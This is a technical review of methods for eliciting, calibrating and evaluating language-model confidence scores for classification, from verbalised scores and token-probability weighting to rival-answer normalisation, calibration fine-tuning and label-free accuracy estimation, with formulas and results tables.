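- In *I-CALM* (2026), four paraphrases of a prompt gave GPT-4o mini similar Brier scores and only slightly different ECEs on a set of factual questions. Changing the format of the confidence score made little difference either.
- In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings, on 100 queries.
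- Xia and colleagues found that scores were more stable across different confidence prompts in larger models.
- Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, and its M-ratio on MMLU changed only from 0.94 to 0.93.

These tests mostly used rewordings of the same request, whereas Yang and colleagues' combined prompt added examples and advice. The tests therefore don't rule out gains from a prompt with more content, and scores that stay stable across rewordings can still be uninformative.

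The results were less reassuring in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (November 2026), which tested a model that labels microscope images of bowel tissue. Changing how the model was asked changed its accuracy. The confidence it stated in a single reply had an AUROC of 0.4975, no better than guessing. A specialised image model may behave differently from a general LLM.

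### A score for every label

A classifier with a fixed list of labels can rate each label instead of only the one it chose. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation*, developed such a method at Amazon and tested it with Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, two older models. It works in three steps:

1. The prompt lists every label with its definition. For each label, the model gives a first assessment, looks for errors in its reasoning, gives a final assessment, and writes a probability that the label is correct.
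2. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer.
3. A formula adjusts the confidence score according to how far the other labels lie from the chosen one.

The last step suits ordered labels, such as ratings from 0 to 4, where mistaking a 3 for a 4 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 0. Each label gets a weight that falls with its distance from the chosen label:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + number of steps from the chosen label)

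adjusted confidence = sum of (probability × weight) ÷ sum of probabilities

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to a rating of 3, 0.3 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 2. The adjusted confidence is 0.6 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.80. If the 0.3 went to a rating of 0 instead, three steps away, the result would be 0.725.

The adjusted score gives partial credit to near misses, so it isn't the chance that the label is correct. If the model gave all five ratings the same probability and chose the middle one, the adjusted confidence would be 0.53, although the probability of that rating was only 0.2. If the labels have no order, as with news topics, the distances between them have no meaning.

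Bodhwani and colleagues tested the steps on 314 conversations between users and an automated assistant, with about 15,000 judgements in all:

| Prompt | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label, no reflection | 0.591 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Every label, with reflection | 0.697 | 0.301 | 0.256 |
| Every label, with reflection and distance weights | 0.740 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| One confidence score, with reflection | 0.687 | 0.080 | 0.110 |

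Reflection improved the ranking but worsened the calibration. Both can happen if it lowers nearly all the scores but lowers those of the wrong labels more. Suppose 85 of 100 labels are right and all 100 have a score of 0.85, so the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. After reflection, the model gives 0.6 to 70 labels, of which 63 are right, and 0.4 to the other 30, of which 22 are right. The AUROC rises to 0.64 because wrong labels are more common in the lower group. But the scores are now far below the accuracy in both groups, so the ECE rises to 0.31.

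The real scores were probably underconfident too. With reflection, the area under the precision-recall curve was above 0.9 even though the ranking was modest, which suggests that most labels, perhaps around 85%, were right. Overconfidence alone can't make the ECE larger than the error rate, which would be about 15% here, so an ECE of 0.301 would have to come largely from scores that were too low.

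The distance formula then lowered the ECE, probably by raising the scores again, and improved the ranking further. The improvement in ranking required information from the other labels, since raising all the scores together wouldn't change their order. But the formula also divides by the sum of the probabilities, and Bodhwani and colleagues didn't test this division without the distance weights, so the distances may have contributed little.

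The last row of the table shows why AUROC alone is not enough to judge the method. A single confidence score with reflection ranked the labels less well than the full method but had less than half its ECE and a lower Brier score. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the low ECE to the data. Some labels were much more common than others, the model predicted them too often, and its scores clustered in a narrow range, which "positively impacts calibration metrics like ECE". Clustering lowers ECE only when the scores lie near the overall accuracy, and the same is true of a constant score.

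On a separate public data set, histograms for helpfulness, one of the rated qualities, show single confidence scores crowded near the top. Rating every label reduced the crowding, and reflection and distance weights reduced it further. The full method also had the best average ECE, Brier score and AUROC of the five versions tested on that data set, so reflection doesn't always lead to poor calibration.

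### Cautious and confident prompts

A prompt can also tell the model to give lower scores. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to "assign low confidence to most of your answers" when GPT-3.5 counted objects in a list. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. With the cautious prompt, answers at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% were right about 10% of the time. The model now gave low scores mainly to wrong answers, so the instruction did more than shift all the scores down.

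The full method asks each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and combines the results:

combined score = mean confidence × answer agreement × confidence agreement

Answer agreement is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. Confidence agreement is 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ mean), which is 1 when all five confidence scores are equal and falls as they spread out. Suppose the five scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The mean confidence is 0.80, the answer agreement is 0.80 and the confidence agreement is 0.82, so the combined score, which is their product, is 0.52. The combined score can't exceed the mean confidence, so the formula works best on overconfident models. It also produces many more distinct values than a single verbalised score.

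The system picks its final answer from the five replies using a separate rule, which doesn't always give the most common answer. The combined score can then refer to a different answer from the one returned. For classification, returning the majority label would avoid this.

Averaged over seven question sets, steering lowered the ECE from 0.418 to 0.207 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.162 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, steering lowered its average ECE from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised its AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. The effect was again clearest in object counting. With reasoning and the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.500 and an ECE of 0.049, as expected from a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence, so its scores did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. With five steered replies, the AUROC rose to 0.933 and the ECE fell to 0.016.

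Other results were worse. On business ethics questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's ECE rose from 0.150 to 0.265, and GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.776. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions are closer to two-label classification, GPT-4's AUROC with reasoning rose only from 0.688 to 0.703.

Some of the gain comes from asking five times. Zhou and colleagues compared steering with five runs of an unchanged prompt on five of the question sets. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was 0.564 with one reply, 0.730 with five unsteered replies and 0.754 with five steered ones. Steering made more difference for Llama 3, where the average was 0.652 with unsteered replies and 0.745 with steered ones. The ordinary GPT-3.5 scores in this comparison don't match those in the paper's main results, so the baselines may come from different runs. A gap as small as GPT-3.5's is therefore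 weak evidence that the steering itself helped.

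## Do token probabilities, repeated queries or rival answers give better scores?

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned a probability to every other digit it could have written, but the written score omits these probabilities. A single score also doesn't show how the model would respond to a differently worded question or how readily it would accept a different label. Several methods recover some of this information without further training. Training can recover more, but it requires access to the model's weights.

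### Weighted digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with its expected value, computed from the token probabilities of its two digits:

score = sum of (10 × d × probability that the tens digit is d) + sum of (d × probability that the units digit is d)

Each sum runs over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes "95" for two reviews, but with different probabilities behind the digits:

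| | Tens digit | Units digit | Written score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 9 (70%), 8 (20%), 7 (10%) | 5 (80%), 8 (10%), 0 (10%) | 95 | 90.8 |
| Review 2 | 9 (95%), 8 (5%) | 5 (90%), 8 (10%) | 95 | 94.8 |

For the first review, the tens digit contributes 63 + 16 + 7 = 86 and the units digit contributes 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8. The two reviews were tied before, but an operator can now set a threshold between them.

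The formula treats the two digits as independent, but a model chooses the second digit after the first. Kumaran and colleagues note that in Gemma 3 27B the second digit depends on both the prompt and the first digit. The units probabilities in the table therefore apply only to numbers that start with 9. An exact calculation would also need the units probabilities after an 8 and after a 7, but a service normally returns only those that follow the digit the model wrote. The error is small when one tens digit has most of the probability. For the first review it can't exceed 0.3 × 4.8, or about 1.4 points.

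A score of 100 causes a larger error because it has three digits. Suppose a model gives "95" a 90% chance and "100" a 10% chance. The true average is 95.5, but the formula treats the "1" of "100" as a tens digit and gives 81 + 1 + 5 = 87. This probably mattered little for Qwen3-32B on the film reviews, where it never wrote 100, but it would matter for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose most common score is 100.

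Neither problem arises if the vocabulary has a single token for each whole number. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training confidence scores, applies the softmax to the logits of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100. The expected value is then the sum of each number times its probability.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared weighted digits with other scores from Qwen3-32B, averaged over their four classification data sets. AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, computed with steps, and the cost is relative to asking for the label alone:

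| Score | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Top-five share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Mean of four verbalised scores | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 45% | 6.8 |

The written scores had at most 12 distinct values on any data set, while the scores weighted by digit probabilities had between 630 and 2,227. Weighting raised AUARC by 2.3 points and AUROC by 0.9. Stepwise AUARC can rise just because a method separates tied items, so the AUROC gain is a better estimate of how much information the digit probabilities added.

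Tie-breaking could account for most of the difference between written and weighted scores that Merdjanovska and colleagues interpret as meaningful. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.89, but when half the items share one score, breaking the ties at random is enough to lower the correlation to 0.94 or less.

On SST-2, weighted digits provided intermediate thresholds, so an operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%.

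Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found much larger gains in ranking when they applied a similar expected value to Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics problems and from 0.690 to 0.782 on programming problems. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues treat the written number as a random draw, so taking the expected value also removes its noise. Merdjanovska and colleagues generated their scores at a temperature of zero, so there was no such noise to remove.

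Calibration hardly improved in either study. Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics fell only from 0.472 to 0.442, because the average of confidence scores that are mostly too high is still too high.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual correction for token probabilities that crowd near 1.0. It divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With two labels, the score becomes:

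probability of the chosen label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ T))

A T above 1 lowers the scores and moves them apart. These four items all have scores above 0.99 before scaling:

| Gap between the logits | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99331 | 0.777 |
| 7 | 0.99909 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.924 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.953 |

The scores now cover almost a fifth of the scale instead of less than a hundredth, but their order is the same, so AUROC and the accuracy of the ten or hundred highest-scored items don't change. The developer chooses T by minimising the average of −ln(probability of the true label) on items with known labels. Sun and colleagues got values of T between 1.9 and 6.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, and recommend using at least 40 labelled items.

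The large gain in coverage that scaling brought for GPT-4o-mini came entirely from the fixed grid of thresholds. With steps of 0.005, the last threshold below 1.0 is 0.995, which corresponds to a gap of 5.3, so the operator can't divide items with larger gaps. With T = 4, a gap of 5.3 gives a score of 0.79, and about 40 thresholds between 0.79 and 0.995 can then divide those items. A threshold at 0.99995 could also divide them without scaling.

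With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of items' scores. Suppose the chosen label leads both rivals by 3 logits on item A, but leads one rival by 2.2 and the other by 10 on item B. Before scaling, A scores 0.909 and B scores 0.900. With T = 4, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.60, because A's two close rivals now take more of the probability than B's one close rival. Whether the new order is better depends on the task, so a developer with many labels should check AUROC before and after scaling.

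Temperature scaling also can't repair token probabilities that no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's label probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to guessing, when the model reasoned before answering. This would be expected if the reasoning settles the label before the model writes it. Verbalised scores still had an AUROC of 0.659.

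Such results don't establish that written scores are better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* describes earlier studies that disagreed about whether token or verbalised confidence is better, and reports that which is better can depend on how they are measured, even for the same answers.

### Ten queries per item

A developer without token probabilities can get finer scores by querying the model more than once. The simplest method is to average several written scores. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, averaging four replies raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705, at about four times the cost of a single score.

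Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of query, with ten of each kind per item. The first kind was sub-questions written by hand for each data set. For MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, these covered features such as shared words, negation and mismatched quantities. The model answered each sub-question in a separate call with a score from 0 to 1 and a short reason. The second kind was paraphrases of the original question. For each paraphrase, the model gave a label and a confidence, which the researchers converted to a class probability.

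Logistic regression then combined the ten numbers x into one:

probability of the positive class = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The regression estimates the weights w and the constant b from labelled items. The researchers then applied temperature scaling to the result for the sub-questions.

#### Why averaging fails

Sub-questions can point in opposite directions. On MNLI, the positive class was "does not follow". A high score for shared words is evidence against that class, and a high score for contradiction is evidence for it. An invented example shows what an average does with them:

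| Correct label | Shared words | Contradiction | Average | Regression with weights −4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Does not follow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 |

In the real tests on MNLI, averaging the sub-questions gave a mean PR-AUC of 0.462, while logistic regression gave 0.912. About 66% of the items were positive, so the average did worse than guessing. Reversing the sub-questions that were negatively correlated with the label raised one average from 0.51 to 0.82, still below the 0.95 of a single written score. Equal weights don't account for differences in the sub-questions' usefulness or direction.

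Averaging also failed for the MNLI paraphrases, with a PR-AUC of 0.587 compared with 0.945 for regression. The paraphrases are all meant to have the same meaning, so their scores shouldn't point in opposite directions. Perhaps some paraphrases reversed the question, or the model treated the wrong label as "yes". Either mistake would be easy to make when the positive class is a negative statement, and regression would correct it by giving the affected paraphrases negative weights.

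#### More levels, but seldom a better order

With sub-questions, regression and temperature scaling, the median number of acceptance levels rose from 6 to 228. The largest group of tied items shrank from 58% of the test set to 3%. But PR-AUC was higher than that of a single written score in only 4 of the 25 combinations of model and data set. Paraphrases raised it in 9 of 25.

These counts may be too pessimistic. The study's PR-AUCs appear to come from straight-line interpolation, which favours scores with few levels, so the single written scores probably had an advantage. But the regression also had an advantage, because it was trained on labelled items that were not used to produce the written scores.

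Weaker models tended to improve. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 66% of the MNLI items correctly, and its PR-AUC rose from 0.799 to 0.905 with sub-questions and to 0.952 with paraphrases. Part of this gain may come from better labels rather than better confidence scores, because the regression can change the model's answer. The average PR-AUC fell by 0.048 among models with more than about 90% accuracy. Strong models have little room to improve, and imperfect regression weights can worsen a ranking that was already good.

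The choice of questions can sharply lower even a strong model's PR-AUC. With sub-questions, GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.976 to 0.772 on BoolQ and from 0.953 to 0.667 on PubMedQA. With paraphrases, it was 0.961 on BoolQ and 0.960 on PubMedQA. Llama 3.1 8B's PR-AUC fell on PubMedQA with both methods, despite its large gain on MNLI.

Two MNLI sentence pairs show how the regression can go wrong. For both pairs, GPT-4o-mini's written score implied a probability of 0.85 that the second sentence did not follow from the first. The regression lowered this to 0.09 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second, because the model had given both pairs high scores on sub-questions with large negative weights, including 0.90 on whether the first sentence's meaning implied the second. The change corrected an error in the first pair, where the second sentence did follow, but replaced a right answer with a confident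 wrong one in the second pair, where it did not.

Ten calls per item are therefore hard to justify for ranking alone unless the single score is weak. An operator might still want sub-questions because the weights and written reasons let a reviewer trace which criterion led to a decision. However, Sun and colleagues don't claim that the reasons faithfully describe how the model reached its scores.

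### Rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that a model often accepts several incompatible answers when asked about each one separately. Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), therefore lowers an answer's confidence score when the model also gives high scores to rival answers.

1. The model answers the question and generates several alternative answers.
2. The model judges each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the others. The confidence is the normalised probability of "Yes" or, without token probabilities, a written number.
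3. A small language model, trained to detect whether one statement implies or contradicts another, gives each rival two weights. The uniqueness weight is low if the rival repeats other rivals, and the contradiction weight is low if it is compatible with the main answer.
4. The confidence in the main answer is divided by the total:

normalised confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ max(1, total)

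total = confidence in the answer + sum of (confidence in a rival × uniqueness × contradiction)

5. The final score is the average of the normalised confidence and the sampling agreement.

In the paper's example, Qwen3 8B was asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. It answered "a gun" and then gave that answer a confidence of 1.00. But it also gave 1.00 to a bomb, 1.00 to a stash of drugs, 0.92 to a set of keys and 0.82 to a jar of spiders. Two versions of a jar of pickles got 0.99 and 1.00, and each counted about half because they repeat each other. "A secret weapon" got 0.97 but counted for little because it is compatible with a gun. The weighted confidences added up to 5.91, so the normalised confidence in "a gun" was 1.00 ÷ 5.91 = 0.17. If half the repeated answers had been "a gun", the final score would have been about 0.33.

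The reference answer was "a machine gun", so the model was at least nearly right. But accepting so many rival answers suggests that it lacked firm information, and a lucky guess would look the same. Low confidence in a correct answer isn't necessarily a fault.

The method improved both calibration and ranking for Qwen3 8B on 1,000 trivia questions:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
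| Probability of "Yes" | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| Normalised by rivals | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |

The share of question pairs with tied scores fell from 33% to 0.2%. Sampling agreement still left 17% of pairs tied after 100 repeats of each question, and it didn't match DINCO's calibration or ranking. DINCO used ten calls, five for rivals and five for agreement, and needed 32% more computation than sampling agreement with a similar number of calls. Removing the weights lowered DINCO's AUROC substantially, to 0.810.

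DINCO's results depended on access to token probabilities. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.786 with the full method but 0.605 with the text-only version, compared with 0.750 for agreement between sampled answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, text-only DINCO also had a lower AUROC than agreement, at 0.697 compared with 0.748. However, the text-only version had a lower ECE than agreement for both models. An operator of a commercial model without token probabilities would therefore get better calibration from rival answers but better ranking from repeated answers.

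#### A fixed list of labels

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on open-ended questions. The procedure is simpler for a classifier because the rival answers are the other labels, which are already known. If exactly one label can be correct, the developer asks about each label in a separate prompt and doesn't need to generate alternatives or use the second language model.

Suppose a model labels two film reviews "negative" with a confidence of 0.95. When asked separately about "positive", it gives 0.05 for the first review and 0.60 for the second. Dividing each "negative" score by the sum of that review's two scores gives 0.95 for the first and 0.61 for the second, so the second review now goes to a person.

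The limit of 1 in the formula also becomes debatable when the list of labels is complete. The limit exists because a list of generated rivals may miss the true answer, in which case low confidence in everything is reasonable. With a complete list, confidences of 0.40 and 0.10 are incoherent too, because they sum to less than 1, and dropping the limit would turn 0.40 into 0.80. But this would raise scores on the items where the model accepted no label, and a developer might prefer to review those.

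The approach is harder to use with many labels because each label needs its own judgement. A task with two sentiment labels needs two judgements per item, while the 26 body parts in Circo's hospital reports would need 26. Judging only the chosen label and its closest rivals would reduce that number. Overlapping labels are also a problem, since a model might reasonably accept both "positive" and "very positive" for the same review.

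It is also uncertain whether models accept rival labels as readily as rival facts. A model classifying a review has the evidence in its prompt, but to answer a trivia question it must rely on what it has learned. Rival answers may therefore improve scores most for labels that need outside knowledge.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a related method, which takes less compute, on classification. They asked for the two most likely labels in one reply, each with a confidence, and used only the first confidence. Compared with a single written score, this raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Qwen3-32B, both measures were also better than those of weighted digits. The method needs no token probabilities, but its scores were as crowded as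 the single written scores.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue against asking a model to score rival answers together, because it can simply adjust the numbers to total 100%, which hides that it would have accepted several of the answers when asked about each separately. Their results support this for trivia, where asking Qwen3 8B for ten guesses in one reply gave an AUROC of only 0.604. Giving two labels from a short list may be easier than giving ten guesses at an open question.

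### Training the model to use the scale

A developer who can change the model's weights has stronger options. Xie and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the calibration and ranking of Qwen3 4B's confidence scores and made thresholds on them usable. They built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions below it from 25% to only 31% with the released model, but from 2% to 84% after fine-tuning.

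Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written raised it to 94.6%. Classification with a one-word label involves no reasoning that fine-tuning could disrupt, so labelled items are enough.

Reinforcement learning can reward calibrated scores directly, for example with a Brier penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and reports better calibration with similar or higher accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers rather than equally on all answers.

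Yet the written scores usually stay concentrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain this by how reinforcement learning explores. The model learns only from scores that it happens to write, and the three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a score below 0.5. The training signal for any one score is:

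signal = probability of writing the score × (average penalty − penalty for that score)

A better confidence score is hard to learn when the model rarely writes it. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a certain kind of question, but writes 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.60 in the other 1%. The expected squared error is 0.3625 for a score of 0.95 and 0.24 for 0.60, which is 0.121 below the average across all replies. Multiplying that difference by the 1% frequency gives a training signal in favour of 0.60 of 0.0012. If the model wrote 0.60 in 30% of its replies, the signal would be 0.026, about 21 times as large.

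Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 answers to each question. Each answer's target score is halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.80 for the right answers and 0.30 for the wrong ones. The researchers then draw equal numbers of answers for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the score from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones.

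These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics sets, similar to its training data, and eight sets of other questions. The reinforcement learning used a Brier penalty:

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other: AUROC | Other: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
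| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT improved the average AUROC and ECE of all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, on both groups of questions. They also say that reinforcement learning alone didn't raise AUROC during training. That claim seems too strong, because the finished model has a far higher AUROC in the table than the original.

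On unfamiliar questions (second row), CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE, but its ranking was worse than the original model's. This is a risk for developers who plan to fine-tune once and use the model on many tasks.

After this training, finer scales gave more informative scores, though the gains shrank. The AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 with three levels (low, medium and high), 0.841 on a scale of 0–9, 0.861 with steps of 0.05 and 0.863 with steps of 0.01. The training had taught the model to use the extra levels, which asking for more digits in the prompt doesn't do.

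Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, replaces written confidence numbers with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the normalised probability of the high-confidence token as the score. Training can then adjust that probability directly after every answer instead of relying on the model to write a better number. On mathematics, CREDO's scores allowed 372 thresholds, compared with 15 to 22 for versions of the same model trained to write their confidence. Accuracy among the 80% most confident answers was 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for the best of those versions, though some of that difference comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

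On programming problems, CREDO had 932 thresholds and its closest rival had 10, but accuracy among the 80% most confident answers was 68.6% for CREDO and 67.9% for the rival, a difference within the margin of error.

Both methods have been tested on problems with long reasoning, not on labelling tasks. For a classifier that answers in one word, the label's normalised probability is already similar to CREDO's score, and ordinary fine-tuning may be enough.

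### Recalibration from examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few labelled examples in the prompt to show the model how to do a task. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, also use those examples as a small test of the model's confidence. They record the model's prediction for each example given only the earlier ones, and compare it with the known label. If the model gave 0.99 to several wrong labels, its 0.99 on the new item deserves less trust.

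A small neural network, CalibFormer, makes the correction. It reads the model's two highest label probabilities at each position, along with how well the model did on the previous example, and produces the chance that the new label is correct. The researchers trained it once, on three LLMs and ten tasks, and then applied it to other models and tasks without further training. The average ECEs with randomly chosen examples were:

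| Model | Uncorrected | Best temperature fitted to the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The correction usually helped a lot on the two test sets for detecting toxic or harmful text. On one of them, WildGuard, it cut Gemma 4 E4B's ECE from 0.253 to 0.054.

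Logistic regression on summaries of the same predictions gives most of the benefit without a neural network. Across three of the models, it had an ECE of 0.057, compared with 0.054 for CalibFormer and 0.181 without correction. Fitting a temperature to the examples is even simpler and needs no training on other tasks.

The method needs label probabilities, which the newest commercial models rarely provide. Dhar and colleagues found that CalibFormer also worked with probabilities estimated from 20 sampled labels, but sampling that many for every example and new item would be expensive.

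The scores are evaluated by expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score. A low ECE alone could come from giving every item a score close to the model's accuracy on the examples. If every prompt contains the same examples, the correction has little new information about which items are likely to be wrong. Choosing the most similar labelled examples for each item could help more, because errors on similar items are evidence about that item.

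## What can confidence scores reveal about a model's ability at a task?

A model's "ability" at a task can mean its accuracy on a data set, its skill at recognising its own errors, or how often it would solve a particular item over many attempts. Confidence scores need a different property to reveal each of these. They show accuracy as long as their mean equals it. They show which labels are wrong if they are lower for wrong labels than for right ones, whatever their mean. They show how often the model would solve each item only if every score matches that item's own success rate.

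A model that is right 80% of the time on 1,000 items might always solve the same 800 and always fail on the other 200, or it might have an 80% chance on every item. A confidence score of 0.80 for every item matches the overall accuracy in both cases. But in the first case, the true success rate is 1 for 800 items and 0 for the other 200, so the score is wrong for every item.

### Accuracy without labels

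The simplest way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled items is to average the confidence scores. For classifier A this gives 0.99, far above its true accuracy of 0.80. For B and C it gives the correct value of 0.80, although C's scores are random and don't help identify its errors. A constant score of 0.80 would give the same estimate. The average can therefore be correct even when the scores have no spread and contain no information about individual items.

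C's average score equals its accuracy because its overconfidence at 0.95 cancels its underconfidence at 0.65 and 0.5. The gap between average score and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so a low ECE guarantees that the average is a good estimate of accuracy on that data set, though the average can also be good when the ECE is high. With one bin per score, C has an ECE of 0.12 even though its average is exact, while A has an ECE of 0.19 and its average is off by the same amount.

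An analyst who has labels for an earlier data set can correct for overconfidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare several ways to do this for image classifiers. One is the difference of confidence:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on labelled data − (mean score on labelled data − mean score on new data)

If A's mean score falls from 0.99 on the labelled items to 0.97 on new ones, its estimated accuracy on the new ones is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. The formula assumes that A is equally overconfident on both sets. This is risky for saturated scores, because a large fall in accuracy may change their mean by only one or two percentage points.

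Another method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On the labelled data, find the threshold for which the share of scores above it equals the accuracy.
2. On the new data, use the share of scores above the same threshold as the estimate.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the labelled items, and 80% of its scores on those items are above a threshold of 0.93. If only 65% of its scores on the new items are above 0.93, its estimated accuracy on them is 65%. The scores needn't be calibrated, since the threshold allows for overconfidence, but they must have enough distinct values to put the threshold in the right place.

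Ties prevent this for A. The share of its scores above a threshold can only be 0, 0.9 or 1, so no threshold matches an accuracy of 0.80, and the closest gives 0.90. B has more distinct scores, but its possible shares are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the method is still off by 0.10 even on the data used to fit it, whereas B's plain average is exact. An analyst can work around ties by counting only a fraction of a tied group. Counting eight-ninths of A's scores of 1.0 gives 0.80, and the analyst can then apply the same fraction to new data.

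All these estimates fail if the items get harder and the scores stay the same. C's scores are random, so their average would still be 0.80 if its accuracy fell to 0.60. An average that matches accuracy on one data set may do so only because that set happened to have the right difficulty. Scores can be used to estimate accuracy across data sets only if they fall when a whole set is harder, but they don't have to differ between the easy and hard items within a set.

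### Predicting accuracy from all the scores

Averaging a model's confidence scores discards most of the information in their histogram. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested whether that information helps estimate the model's ability at a task. They used OPT and LLaMA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are now obsolete. Each model answered questions from 91 data sets, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

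For each data set, the researchers sorted the confidence scores from lowest to highest and recorded the score at 20 or 100 evenly spaced positions. They call these recorded scores a confidence profile. They then trained a small program, the meta-model, to predict accuracy from the profile, using data sets with known answers, and tested it on data sets it had not seen. A meta-model can learn, for example, that when 90% of the scores in a profile are near 1.0, accuracy has usually been about 80%.

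These are the average errors in percentage points over the four language models. The first row is for a meta-model built from decision trees:

| Method | MMLU | Other multiple-choice | Questions without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence profile | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average confidence | 6.3 | 9.0 | – |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.0 | 6.9 | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 22.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
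| Mean accuracy on the other data sets | 5.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |

The best meta-model outperformed every competing method in eight of the twelve combinations of language model and question collection. But on MMLU, the method in the last row of the table, which uses no confidence scores, was the most accurate for three of the four models. The two OPT models got about 27% of the MMLU questions right, while guessing among the four options would get 25%. Their accuracy hardly differed between subjects, so there was little variation to predict.

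Fu and colleagues also compared the profile with labelling a few test items and measuring accuracy on those. On average, the meta-model's estimate was as accurate as one from about 40 labelled items, with a range from 8 to 128. Forty labels give only modest precision, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way for a model with 80% accuracy. Someone who can spend an hour labelling would get the same precision without first collecting dozens of other data sets.

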